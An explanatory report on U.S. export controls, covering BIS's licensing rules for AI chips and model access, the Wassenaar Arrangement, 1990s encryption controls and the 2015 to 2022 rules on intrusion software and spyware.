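# U.S. export controls on AI chips and hacking software, and their extension to AI models and computing power

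## How U.S. export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers abroad. In the United States, the State Department runs the controls on weapons, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles most of the rest. It mainly controls "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has used its powers to limit China's access to the advanced chips used for modern artificial intelligence (AI). It also controls some hacking software, though its first attempt to do so, in 2015, drew heavy criticism. In 2025 and 2026, the U.S. government moved to extend the same legal powers to AI models and to computing power that foreign companies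 rent over the internet.

### The agency and its legal basis

BIS writes the export rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 730—General Information* (2001) uses the agency's earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration. An under secretary heads the agency. Its two main units are Export Administration, which handles licensing and technical policy, and Export Enforcement.

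Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the president signed in August 2018. The detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), are older than ECRA. The Commerce Department wrote them mainly to carry out a temporary 1979 law, and whenever that law lapsed, presidents kept the rules in force with emergency powers. As of July 2025, the introductory part of the EAR, BIS's *Part 730*, still named the 1979 law as the main authority.

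ECRA gives BIS broad authority. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites one section that lets the agency regulate exports, "reexports" (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Another section lets it keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. The government can therefore normally control a new kind of chip through a new BIS rule, without a new act of Congress.

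### What counts as an export

BIS's *Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the word, covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", including a crate sent by ship or an email sent abroad.

Export controls also cover some transfers within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export". The rule applies to technology and to source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the version that a machine runs. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

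The trigger is a "release", which requires the recipient to learn something about the technology itself. A demonstration or a spoken briefing can be enough. But BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that a theoretical chance to obtain the technology is not one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### Is the item subject to the EAR?

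BIS's *Part 732* sets out the series of questions an exporter works through and condenses them into a one-page flow chart. The first question is jurisdiction, meaning whether the item is "subject to the EAR". If it is not, the exporter has no obligations under the EAR.

Goods exported from the United States are generally subject to the EAR, and U.S.-origin goods remain subject to them wherever they go. The main exceptions are items under another agency's exclusive control, such as most weapons, which the State Department controls, and technology and software that are already publicly available. The exception for public material has narrow limits, and doesn't cover files used to make firearms or some encryption software. U.S. citizens and companies also may not use published material to support weapons proliferation.

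Foreign-made goods can come under U.S. control in two ways. First, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a minimal ("de minimis") share of controlled U.S. parts, software or technology. Second, the foreign direct product rule covers products based on how they were made, so it can apply even when the finished product contains nothing American.

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* collects several such rules. Each has a product test, which a foreign item meets if it is the direct product of specified U.S. technology or software, or if it came from a factory whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the product of such technology. Each rule also has a test of destination or buyer, so the same item may be subject to U.S. controls when shipped to one customer but not to another.

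A penalty against the German company Robert Bosch shows how far U.S. export controls reach. Two Bosch subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software in Germany, using equipment derived from U.S. technology. Some of these products went to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates, which were on a BIS blacklist. A direct product rule from 2020 required U.S. licenses for them, and Bosch had none. In June 2026, the company agreed to pay about $36 million. According to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that Bosch's small U.S. export compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared.

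### What is it, and where is it going?

If an item is subject to the EAR, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which has over 3,000 entries according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, which here is the know-how to develop, produce or use something.

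Exporters classify their own products. They can ask BIS for an official classification, but misclassifying an item is no defense for exporting it without a required license. Anything subject to the EAR that matches no entry goes into a residual class, EAR99, which includes most ordinary consumer goods.

The entry lists the reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X where the country's row meets the reason's column means that the export needs a license. Some entries list destinations themselves instead of using the chart, and a separate part of the EAR covers a few embargoed countries.

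BIS also sorts countries into groups, which many rules refer to. Group A:5 consists mostly of close U.S. partners. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 contains those that raise missile concerns. Group D:5 contains countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Membership is a political decision and changes over time. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026, and in July BIS announced that it would move the United Arab Emirates out of D:4 and into A:5, citing the country's military partnership with the United States.

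BIS argues in its introduction to the EAR that the rules are long and technical because precise parameters let companies work out for themselves how the rules apply, whereas vaguer criteria would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. That is a fair argument for the control list, but it is much harder to apply to the next set of tools.

### Who will use it, and for what?

In addition to the list and the chart, the EAR contain ten "general prohibitions". Seven of them apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, unless the rules provide otherwise. The important one here concerns end uses and end users.

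An end-use control requires a license based on how the buyer will use an item. The classic cases are uses in nuclear, chemical and missile programs. These controls usually depend on what the exporter knows, and "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking.

The Entity List applies the same idea to named buyers. It covers foreign companies, research institutes and other organizations that the government reasonably believes are acting against U.S. national security or foreign policy interests, or are at significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on it. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will treat applications. The section of the EAR that governs the list allows almost no exceptions to these license requirements. BIS can also list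 an address without naming a company if many suspect firms share it.

For a long time the restrictions applied only to entities named on the list, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS began applying them to any company at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" within about six weeks, during trade talks with China, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. For now, an exporter who checks only the names still meets the list's literal requirements, although a hidden link to a listed buyer can create liability in other ways.

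The most flexible tool is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular item, use or customer. The item need not be on any list, and BIS gives no public notice, so the company's competitors may not know of the requirement at first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

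### Exceptions and the review of applications

Exporters do not always have to apply for a license when one is required, because the EAR contain license exceptions, which are standing permissions for anyone who meets the stated conditions. For example, License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization lets companies send many sensitive items to countries in Country Group A:5 without an application. Exceptions mostly apply to requirements that come from the control list, and seldom to the prohibitions on end uses, end users and embargoed countries.

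Most exports don't require a license application, because the item isn't on the control list, the country chart shows no license requirement for the destination, or an exception applies. BIS says "a relatively small percentage" of exports require an application. In a cost estimate for its rule on hacking tools, *Information Security Controls* (2021), BIS used 12.1 percent as the share of all exports subject to a license requirement.

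If a license application is necessary, its chances depend on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects the application unless the applicant can show something unusual. This is the general policy for companies on the Entity List. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the application unless there is a reason to refuse it. BIS adopted this policy in September 2025 for exports to Syria that support telecommunications, water supply, power generation and other civil services. Under case-by-case review, there is no presumption either way.

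These policies deserve as much attention as the control list, because BIS can change them without changing the list. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to China with case-by-case review for sellers who meet certain conditions. The chips still needed a license.

### One chip, two destinations

Suppose a distributor in California wants to sell a batch of H200 chips to a German carmaker for a data center near Munich. The chips are in the United States, so they are subject to the EAR, which classifies them as 3A090. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license to send such chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also requires one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,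 Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to unauthorized buyers or uses. Germany is in none of these categories.

The distributor still has to check the carmaker and the other parties to the sale against the Entity List, find out who owns the carmaker, and ask what the data center is for. If the carmaker will run its own crash simulations there, the distributor can ship the chips and marks the shipment "No License Required". The distributor would need a license if the carmaker's parent company had its headquarters in China, or if the carmaker planned to supply large amounts of the data center's computing power to Chinese companies.

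Now the distributor gets the same order from a carmaker in Shanghai. Jurisdiction and classification are the same as before, but China is in group D:5, so the sale needs a license. If the buyer is not on the Entity List and no exception fits, the distributor applies under the January 2026 policy. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, it must show that the sale will not reduce the chip production capacity available to U.S. customers, that the buyer has export compliance procedures and screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. BIS then decides the application on its merits. For a chip more powerful than the H200 group, the distributor would still face a presumption of denial.

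The carmaker's office chairs, by contrast, are EAR99. They could go to Shanghai without a license unless the buyer was on the Entity List or planned to use them for a prohibited purpose.

### How BIS changes the rules

A U.S. agency that wants a new regulation normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, considers them and then issues a final rule. ECRA exempts BIS from this procedure. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which has legal force while the public is still commenting on it.

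The November 2026 interim final rule on advanced chips, for example, took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection on November 16. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the public 60 days after publication to comment. An interim final rule can also take effect after the comment period closes. BIS published the hacking-tool rule in October 2021, and it took effect in January 2022, after comments had closed.

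Imposing export controls quickly is useful because a long public debate would give buyers time to stockpile. But it also means that affected companies tend to find the mistakes in a rule after it binds them. BIS can also withdraw a rule quickly, as it did with the Affiliates Rule.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of the U.S. control list comes from international groups. The main one for electronics and software is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from July 1996. Its 42 member states agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. According to CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, it replaced a Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), but has weaker powers. Wassenaar has no designated target country, and no member can block another's exports.

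The Wassenaar Arrangement is also voluntary. The members negotiate a text, and each government decides when and how to write it into its own law. Until a government does so, companies in that country have no new obligation. In 2013 the members agreed to control certain items connected with "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools. The European Union acted on much of this well before the United States did. BIS published a proposal in 2015, met strong objections from the security industry, and then sought changes to the Wassenaar text. The U.S. rule took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the members' first decision.

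Changes to the Wassenaar lists require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block them. The proceedings are confidential, but CSIS notes an argument that the 2022 round likely showed Russia's ability to block additional controls. Partly for this reason, U.S. officials have looked for ways around the arrangement. Governments may control items that are not on the lists, and the United States does. But when the United States controls an item alone, sellers in other countries can take over the business unless their own governments adopt similar controls or a foreign direct product rule brings their goods under U.S. law.

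### Chips, weights and access

An exporter can send abroad or sell at least three things related to AI: computing power, model weights, and use of a model through an interface. Computing power, or "compute," is what AI runs on, and at the leading edge it comes from large numbers of advanced chips in data centers. During training, those chips process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the complete working model, so anyone who copies both has the model. Most users never receive the weights. They type a prompt into an interface, and a computer in the company's data center runs the model and sends back an answer. In its documents from the second half of 2026, BIS uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" for what nearly everyone else calls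 AI.

Chips fit easily under the EAR because they are physical goods. Model weights are a file, but the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that handing them over is probably a release of technology, so the rules on exports and deemed exports would apply. Remote access is harder to classify, because a person who rents chips over a network receives no chips, and a person who sends prompts to a model sees neither its weights nor its source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

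## Encryption and the 2015 proposal on hacking software

Before BIS turned to hacking tools, the U.S. government spent years trying to control exports of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The main aim was to keep the government able to read foreign communications. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), argued that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets deny the government information "vital to national security interests". But banks, companies and researchers needed the same software. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019), the fight over these controls also produced an energetic tradition of activism, and some of the same groups took up the cause again in 2015.

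### Encryption, from munition to retail product

In 1991 the software engineer Philip Zimmermann finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting messages. That June someone posted it on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and it spread around the world. The government classed PGP as a munition, so exporting it without a license was a felony (Weise, 1996, *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*). In 1993 Zimmermann learned that federal prosecutors were investigating how the program had gone abroad. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described such programs as very hard to control.

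Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. Zimmermann had said throughout that he did not put PGP on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutor gave no reason but stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

Later that year President Bill Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's control list. The State Department kept only encryption made for military use (Department of State, *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations*, 1996). In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) gave the Justice Department the right to review license applications. He also declared that encryption software needed controls because of its "functional capacity", meaning what it does on a computer,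 and not because of any information it might convey. This wording was relevant to a lawsuit already under way, in which a mathematician argued that his code was speech.

The Commerce Department's rules sorted products partly by key length. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, which an eavesdropper can try one by one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. The rule published in the Federal Register (1996) that December allowed mass-market software with 40-bit keys to be released from the special encryption controls after a review that might take only seven days.

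Makers of 56-bit products could export them without individual licenses for two years only if they promised to develop or sell products with "key recovery". This feature lets officials with legal authority obtain the readable text without the user's knowledge. The agency checked each company's progress every six months. Encryption that qualified for none of these arrangements generally needed a license for every destination except Canada.

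Encryption limited to a fixed key length gets weaker as computers get faster, because trying every key takes less time. Ruohonen and Kimppa cite the growing scientific evidence against weak encryption methods as one reason the Clinton administration's policy failed. Foreign customers who knew that a U.S. product was weak could also look for a stronger one elsewhere. Clinton's order had declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products were available, and had set aside the usual legal provisions on foreign availability.

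In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to stop controlling 56-bit encryption products and mass-market products of up to 64 bits. By January 2000, when the United States put those changes into its own rules, it no longer used key length as the main test of which products to control.

### Source code as speech

Meanwhile, two professors had challenged the licensing system in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later wrote out the code's steps in plain English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, officials told him he needed a license for all three. They exempted the paper in 1995, after he sued. Under the later Commerce rules, Bernstein could export the code in print without a license, but he needed one to export it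 on a floppy disk or post it on a website that foreigners could reach.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that the rules were a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which courts rarely accept under the First Amendment. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed contrary to national security or foreign policy. Once an application went to the president, there was no deadline for a decision, and the applicant could not ask a court to review the outcome. But in September 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion.

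With the rehearing still pending, the government loosened the rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses abroad, usually after a one-time review. Companies could also export widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Programmers could post free source code online if they emailed the agency a copy or the web address. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. In the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000), Commerce Secretary William Daley said the change adjusted the rules to "marketplace realities".

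Companies had warned that the European Union might soon let encryption move freely among its members and other chosen countries, and the January rule included a promise that U.S. exporters would not be put at a disadvantage if it did. The EU removed its internal controls that year. The Bureau of Export Administration then issued a second rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which eased exports to EU members and eight other countries, including sales to their governments.

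The other professor, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. Officials had told him that he could send a printed chapter of his textbook abroad without a license, but that he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), a second federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

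The judges added that what code does when it runs still affects how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

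CSIS cites the *Bernstein* cases as showing that the First Amendment covers source code. *Junger* is the stronger authority, since the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*. Neither appeals court left a ruling in force that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but foreign competition and the growth of online commerce probably did at least as much to end the strict controls.

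Some encryption controls remained in place, including the one-time reviews. They mattered again in 2015 because many hacking tools contain encryption, and BIS already controlled those tools for that reason.

### Why Wassenaar added hacking tools

The next attempt to control security software followed growing evidence in the early 2010s that Western companies were selling spyware to repressive states. Users of the spyware FinFisher allegedly targeted 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). A French company, Amesys, had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. At Wassenaar, Britain led the work on spyware, and France backed a control on monitoring systems. Privacy International,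 a British campaign group, cautiously welcomed both, although it had fought the encryption controls in the 1990s.

The monitoring entry covered equipment for national-scale networks only if it performed every function on a list, including extracting the content of messages, indexing it and mapping a person's relationships. BIS estimated that only five or six systems would need licenses, according to Privacy International. The entry later drew few complaints.

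The spyware entry depended on a definition of "intrusion software". A program must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make another program leave its normal path and run instructions from outside. The definition explicitly excludes some tools, including debuggers, which programmers use to find errors, and software that enforces copyright.

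The members controlled equipment and software "specially designed" or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For FinFisher, this meant the systems customers used to infect a target's computer through fake websites or fake software updates, and then to send commands to the spyware. British officials told Privacy International that a control on intrusion software itself would have kept researchers from sharing samples of it. It could also have required anyone who crossed a border with such software on a device to get an export license.

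But the members also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, so an explanation of how to write attack code was controlled even though the finished code was not. This difference caused most of the trouble in 2015.

Another weakness of the definition was that it described a technique without regard to who used it or why. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, pointed out in a comment to BIS that defenders use the same methods. For example, Cisco had released a tool for victims of TeslaCrypt, a program that locks people's files for ransom. The tool had to break through the ransomware's defenses to recover the files, and Bratus argued that it met every part of the definition. Ruohonen and Kimppa found the definition too narrow as well as too broad, since many attacks exploit a simple logical error and don't need to run instructions from outside.

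### What BIS proposed in May 2015

EU countries began applying the new entries at the start of 2015. On May 20, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own version, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It copied the Wassenaar entries almost word for word but chose strict license requirements for them.

Exporters would need a license for every destination except Canada. Almost no license exceptions would apply, apart from some exports to or for the U.S. government. Companies could not use the exceptions for mass-market software or for sensitive exports to close partners, and there would be no exception for a U.S. company sending a tool to its own foreign office.

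BIS did promise favorable treatment for some applications, including those for most foreign subsidiaries of U.S. companies and for government users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would also favor applications for "foreign commercial partners" in Country Group A:5 if they had a contract with the U.S. company and a business need for its information. It would review other applications case by case, with human rights as one consideration.

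The harshest part of the proposal was a policy of "presumptive denial" for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, generally one that the software's maker does not yet know about. A rootkit is software that changes how an operating system behaves, often to hide an intruder. BIS defined neither term. Bratus objected that researchers use "zero-day" to mean little more than "new", and that antivirus products also use rootkit techniques.

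Two sentences in BIS's introduction to the rule caused particular alarm. In one, BIS said the controlled tools included products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its network to find weak points. In the other, BIS wrote that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Both sentences were BIS's interpretation of the Wassenaar entries and did not appear in the proposed entries, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a U.S. digital rights group, treated them as additions to the control list. Exporters still had good reason to take the agency's interpretation seriously.

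BIS seems to have expected a small effect. Its officials told Privacy International that a first review had found that the spyware entry would cover only a handful of technologies. Most of them already needed approval as encryption products, and BIS planned to issue broad licenses to make up for the lost exceptions. Still, BIS said in the proposal that it did not know the rule's impact. It asked companies how many more applications they would have to file and whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

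### A researcher reports a flaw

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a previously unknown flaw in a German company's industrial control software and emails the company three things to help it fix the flaw. The first is a description of the flaw and its cause. The second is a proof of concept, a short program that uses the flaw to open the calculator on a Windows computer. Opening the calculator is harmless, but an attacker who can do that can usually run other programs too. The third explains how to get around the computer's protections and make the attack work every time.

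Critics thought the email would require a license. It crosses a border, so it is an export, and the write-up is unpublished research on how to exploit a computer, which matches the wording of BIS's introduction. Because the flaw is new, the policy of presumptive denial might also apply. EFF (2015) wrote that, on its face, the proposal appeared to prohibit sharing vulnerability research without a license.

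BIS replied in June with a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), which Bratus quoted and disputed at length. BIS said the researcher could send the description without a license because the rule did not cover information about a flaw or its causes. The proof of concept might well be intrusion software, but BIS said it needed no license either, because the rule did not control intrusion software. BIS also said its zero-day policy applied to tools that contained or delivered zero-day exploits, not to the exploits themselves.

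BIS acknowledged that a researcher who privately disclosed an exploit to a foreign company might need a license for an accompanying write-up if it contained information for developing intrusion software. That information would fall outside the EAR, under the exclusion for published material, if the researcher and the company understood that it would become public.

A bare report of a flaw needed no license, so the critics' broadest claim was wrong. But their narrower objection holds up, because the write-up is often the most useful part. Without it, Bratus argued, the company has to rediscover what the researcher already knows, and its patch may block the sample program but leave the underlying flaw in place. He also doubted that anyone could separate the "cause" of an unknown flaw from the knowledge needed to exploit it.

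The exclusion for published material also gave researchers an odd incentive to publish. Factories and power companies often can't update their systems quickly, so the German company might want to keep the details secret. The researcher might then need a license to help the company, but wouldn't need one if they intended to publish everything.

The license process would not have helped the researcher much. An independent researcher with no contract with the German company could hardly claim it as a "foreign commercial partner", so BIS would have reviewed the application case by case. The researcher might also have needed a license even before sending anything to Germany. If a foreign graduate student in the same lab helped with the write-up, sharing it with the student could count as a deemed export, and BIS confirmed that the proposal had no exceptions for deemed exports. Bratus, who supervised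 many foreign students, said his work on "smart grid" electrical equipment had been possible only under confidentiality agreements. Research under such agreements could not rely on the exclusion for published material.

The rule on tools caused similar problems. Security analysts run captured malware in a "sandbox", an isolated environment where they can watch what it does. Bratus argued that the entry would cover sandboxes because they communicate with intrusion software. He made the same argument about popular free programs such as Metasploit, which helps testers build and launch exploits, but that argument was weaker because BIS had confirmed that publicly available software stayed outside the rules. Commercial tools had no such exemption. Iván Arce, a security expert whom Bratus consulted, described a foreign subsidiary that wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Its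 U.S. headquarters already owns Canvas, a commercial testing tool, but would need a license to send it over, and attackers could use the flaw in the meantime.

### The comments

BIS later reported that it had received almost 300 comments. The main complaints were shared by many commenters, who wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the intended products. Many objected that the rule would put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work, and many warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research.

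Martin and Willis, a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would have to request thousands of licenses, "maybe even tens of thousands". BIS had found only a handful of technologies because it counted kinds of products, while Google was thinking of everyday communication among engineers in many countries, including emails, bug reports, code reviews and even some conversations in person. Google did not publish a calculation with its estimate, and BIS might have covered many of these exchanges with a few broad licenses, but the agency had not yet said what those licenses would allow.

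Google asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer, and for freedom to share information with its own engineers wherever they worked. It also wanted a simple flowchart showing when a license was needed.

According to Defense Daily, four members of Congress from both parties sent a joint comment: Jim Langevin, David Schweikert, Ted Lieu and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security. They sympathized with the rule's aim but feared that it could "unintentionally weaken our security posture". They thought BIS had drawn a misguided line between offensive and defensive tools. For example, a company might need a zero-day exploit to learn how its systems would respond to a previously unseen attack. They also warned that the deemed export rule could slow the disclosure of flaws. Langevin added that a company might need a license even to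 share a flaw internally if a foreign employee would see it.

Eric Wenger, a policy director at Cisco, wrote that it was unrealistic to expect all the resources for securing large networks to "sit inside one country".

Human rights groups wanted BIS to keep some control. Privacy International argued that export licensing could stop companies from selling spyware to the world's most repressive governments. It had some early evidence that the European rules were having an effect. The Italian spyware company Hacking Team said it was complying with them, and German authorities had received applications to export spyware. This showed that companies were using the licensing system, but not that governments were refusing the worst sales. In July 2015 hackers broke into Hacking Team and exposed its alleged dealings with countries such as Sudan, which strengthened the case for overseeing the trade.

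Ruohonen and Kimppa describe a split, with EFF close to the security industry and other groups in favor of controls on offensive tools. The split had limits, since EFF, Human Rights Watch and several other organizations signed a joint comment asking BIS to narrow the rule without abandoning control of spyware. They proposed exceptions for mass-market security software and for defensive use by private buyers. For everything else, they wanted BIS to judge applications mainly by the risk to human rights. They argued that mass-market software posed less of a threat than systems designed for and sold to governments.

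### The return to Wassenaar

BIS could have tried to solve the problem alone. The worldwide license requirement, the lack of exceptions and the zero-day policy were all American choices, and Britain was applying the same Wassenaar entries with less disruption. British officials had told Privacy International that Britain's rules did not restrict vulnerability research or reporting. One could conclude from this that BIS only needed a milder rule.

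But some of the difficulty came from the Wassenaar text itself, which controlled anything specially designed to "communicate with" intrusion software, as well as technology for developing intrusion software. An agency could read those words narrowly, but companies would then depend on its goodwill. Google argued that only the Wassenaar members could fix the scope of the controls.

BIS came to a similar view and decided not to amend its proposal. The United States instead returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to negotiate a new text. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, it wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether. The other members did not agree, and the definition stayed.

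In December 2017 Wassenaar published three significant changes. One changed the entries for equipment and software to refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, replacing loose language about operating and communicating with it. BIS said this aimed the control more precisely at tools that people can use maliciously. The new wording is much less likely to cover a sandbox that only observes malware.

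The members also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack). This exclusion covers the Boston researcher's write-up, even if the German company never publishes it. Finally, they excluded software that only provides basic updates and upgrades. Bratus had warned that some update tools could fall under the original entry, because they have to get past a program's protections to repair it.

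The amended entries still cover much of what had worried security companies. They cover a commercial product that delivers exploits and then controls the machines they compromise, whether the customer is a bank testing its own network or a secret police force. Because the entries don't distinguish between those buyers, each country has to do so through its licensing rules.

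## The hacking-tool rule in force since 2022 and the listing of spyware firms

BIS wrote the amended Wassenaar entries into U.S. law through an interim final rule published on October 21, 2021. Unlike the 2015 proposal, the rule included a broad license exception that lets most sales go ahead without an application. BIS received 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015, according to the Federal Register (2022).

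Several commenters complained that the rule was complicated. BIS had planned to apply it from January 19, 2022, but a week before that date it postponed the start to March 7 and used the time to prepare guidance. On May 26 it issued a final rule that rewrote parts of the license exception but left the main entries unchanged. The exception had not changed again by August 2026.

### What the entries cover

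ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004 cover equipment and software, respectively, that are "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software, deliver it to a target, or command and control it. ECCN 4E001 covers the related know-how, including technology for making or using the tools (4E001.a) and for developing intrusion software (4E001.c).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still does not control intrusion software itself, so an unpublished exploit is normally EAR99. According to the bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), the same is true of a program that meets the definition of intrusion software and can also deliver or control other intrusion software. Read literally, this guidance could exclude some capable attack tools from 4D004, although the State Department may control exploits made for military use.

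The last entry, 5A001.j, covers internet monitoring systems, but only those that tap a backbone network carrying the data of an entire city or country. It does not cover firewalls or systems that can handle only a campus or a neighborhood. BIS set no numerical threshold because backbone networks vary so much in size.

Older controls take precedence over the new entries in two areas. Equipment for secretly intercepting communications stays under the "surreptitious listening" controls, which require a license for every destination. Testing tools with working encryption stay under the encryption entry, 5D002, which has its own license exception. Since commercial testing tools typically encrypt data, many are not covered by the new entry 4D004.

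At first, this overlap let a seller add encryption to a hacking tool and export it under the encryption exception, even if the buyer planned to break into other people's computers. BIS closed this loophole in May 2022 by adding a ban on such uses to the exception.

### Reporting flaws and responding to attacks

The 2017 exclusions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" became a note to 4E001. To qualify, information must be shared with those responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the attack, or for coordinating that work, and it must be shared for that purpose. BIS's examples of recipients include network administrators, software developers, emergency response teams and the organizers of "bug bounty" programs, which pay people to find flaws.

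Some commenters found this too narrow, since researchers also share information when nobody is fixing a particular flaw. BIS refused to widen the definitions, answering that the controls had never covered much of what worried the commenters, such as descriptions of attackers' methods or lists of vulnerable products. That answer is fair for that kind of material, but two researchers in different countries who trade unpublished methods for writing exploits still need the license exception.

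The note also covers only technology, so a company that sends a controlled tool to a customer under attack must rely on the license exception too. The 2017 exclusion for software updates, now a note to 4D004, applies only if the system's owner authorizes the update and the update does not produce intrusion software or a controlled tool.

### License Exception ACE, test by test

The intrusion tools would need a license for almost every destination without License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which removes most of that requirement. The exception's current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, amounts to four tests.

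The exporter first checks the destination. ACE never covers exports to countries in groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran and Cuba, even if the tool would help a victim of an attack.

The exporter then checks whether the recipient is a "government end user". ACE generally excludes government end users of every country in groups D:1 to D:5, again even for incident response. Besides ministries, the term covers state research institutes, as well as utilities, airlines, ports and arms dealers in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the votes or can appoint most of the board.

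The rule also covers anyone acting on a government's behalf. One commenter objected that companies would have to check a researcher's affiliations before discussing a security flaw, which would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check but kept the requirement, because otherwise a restricted government could obtain tools through a contractor.

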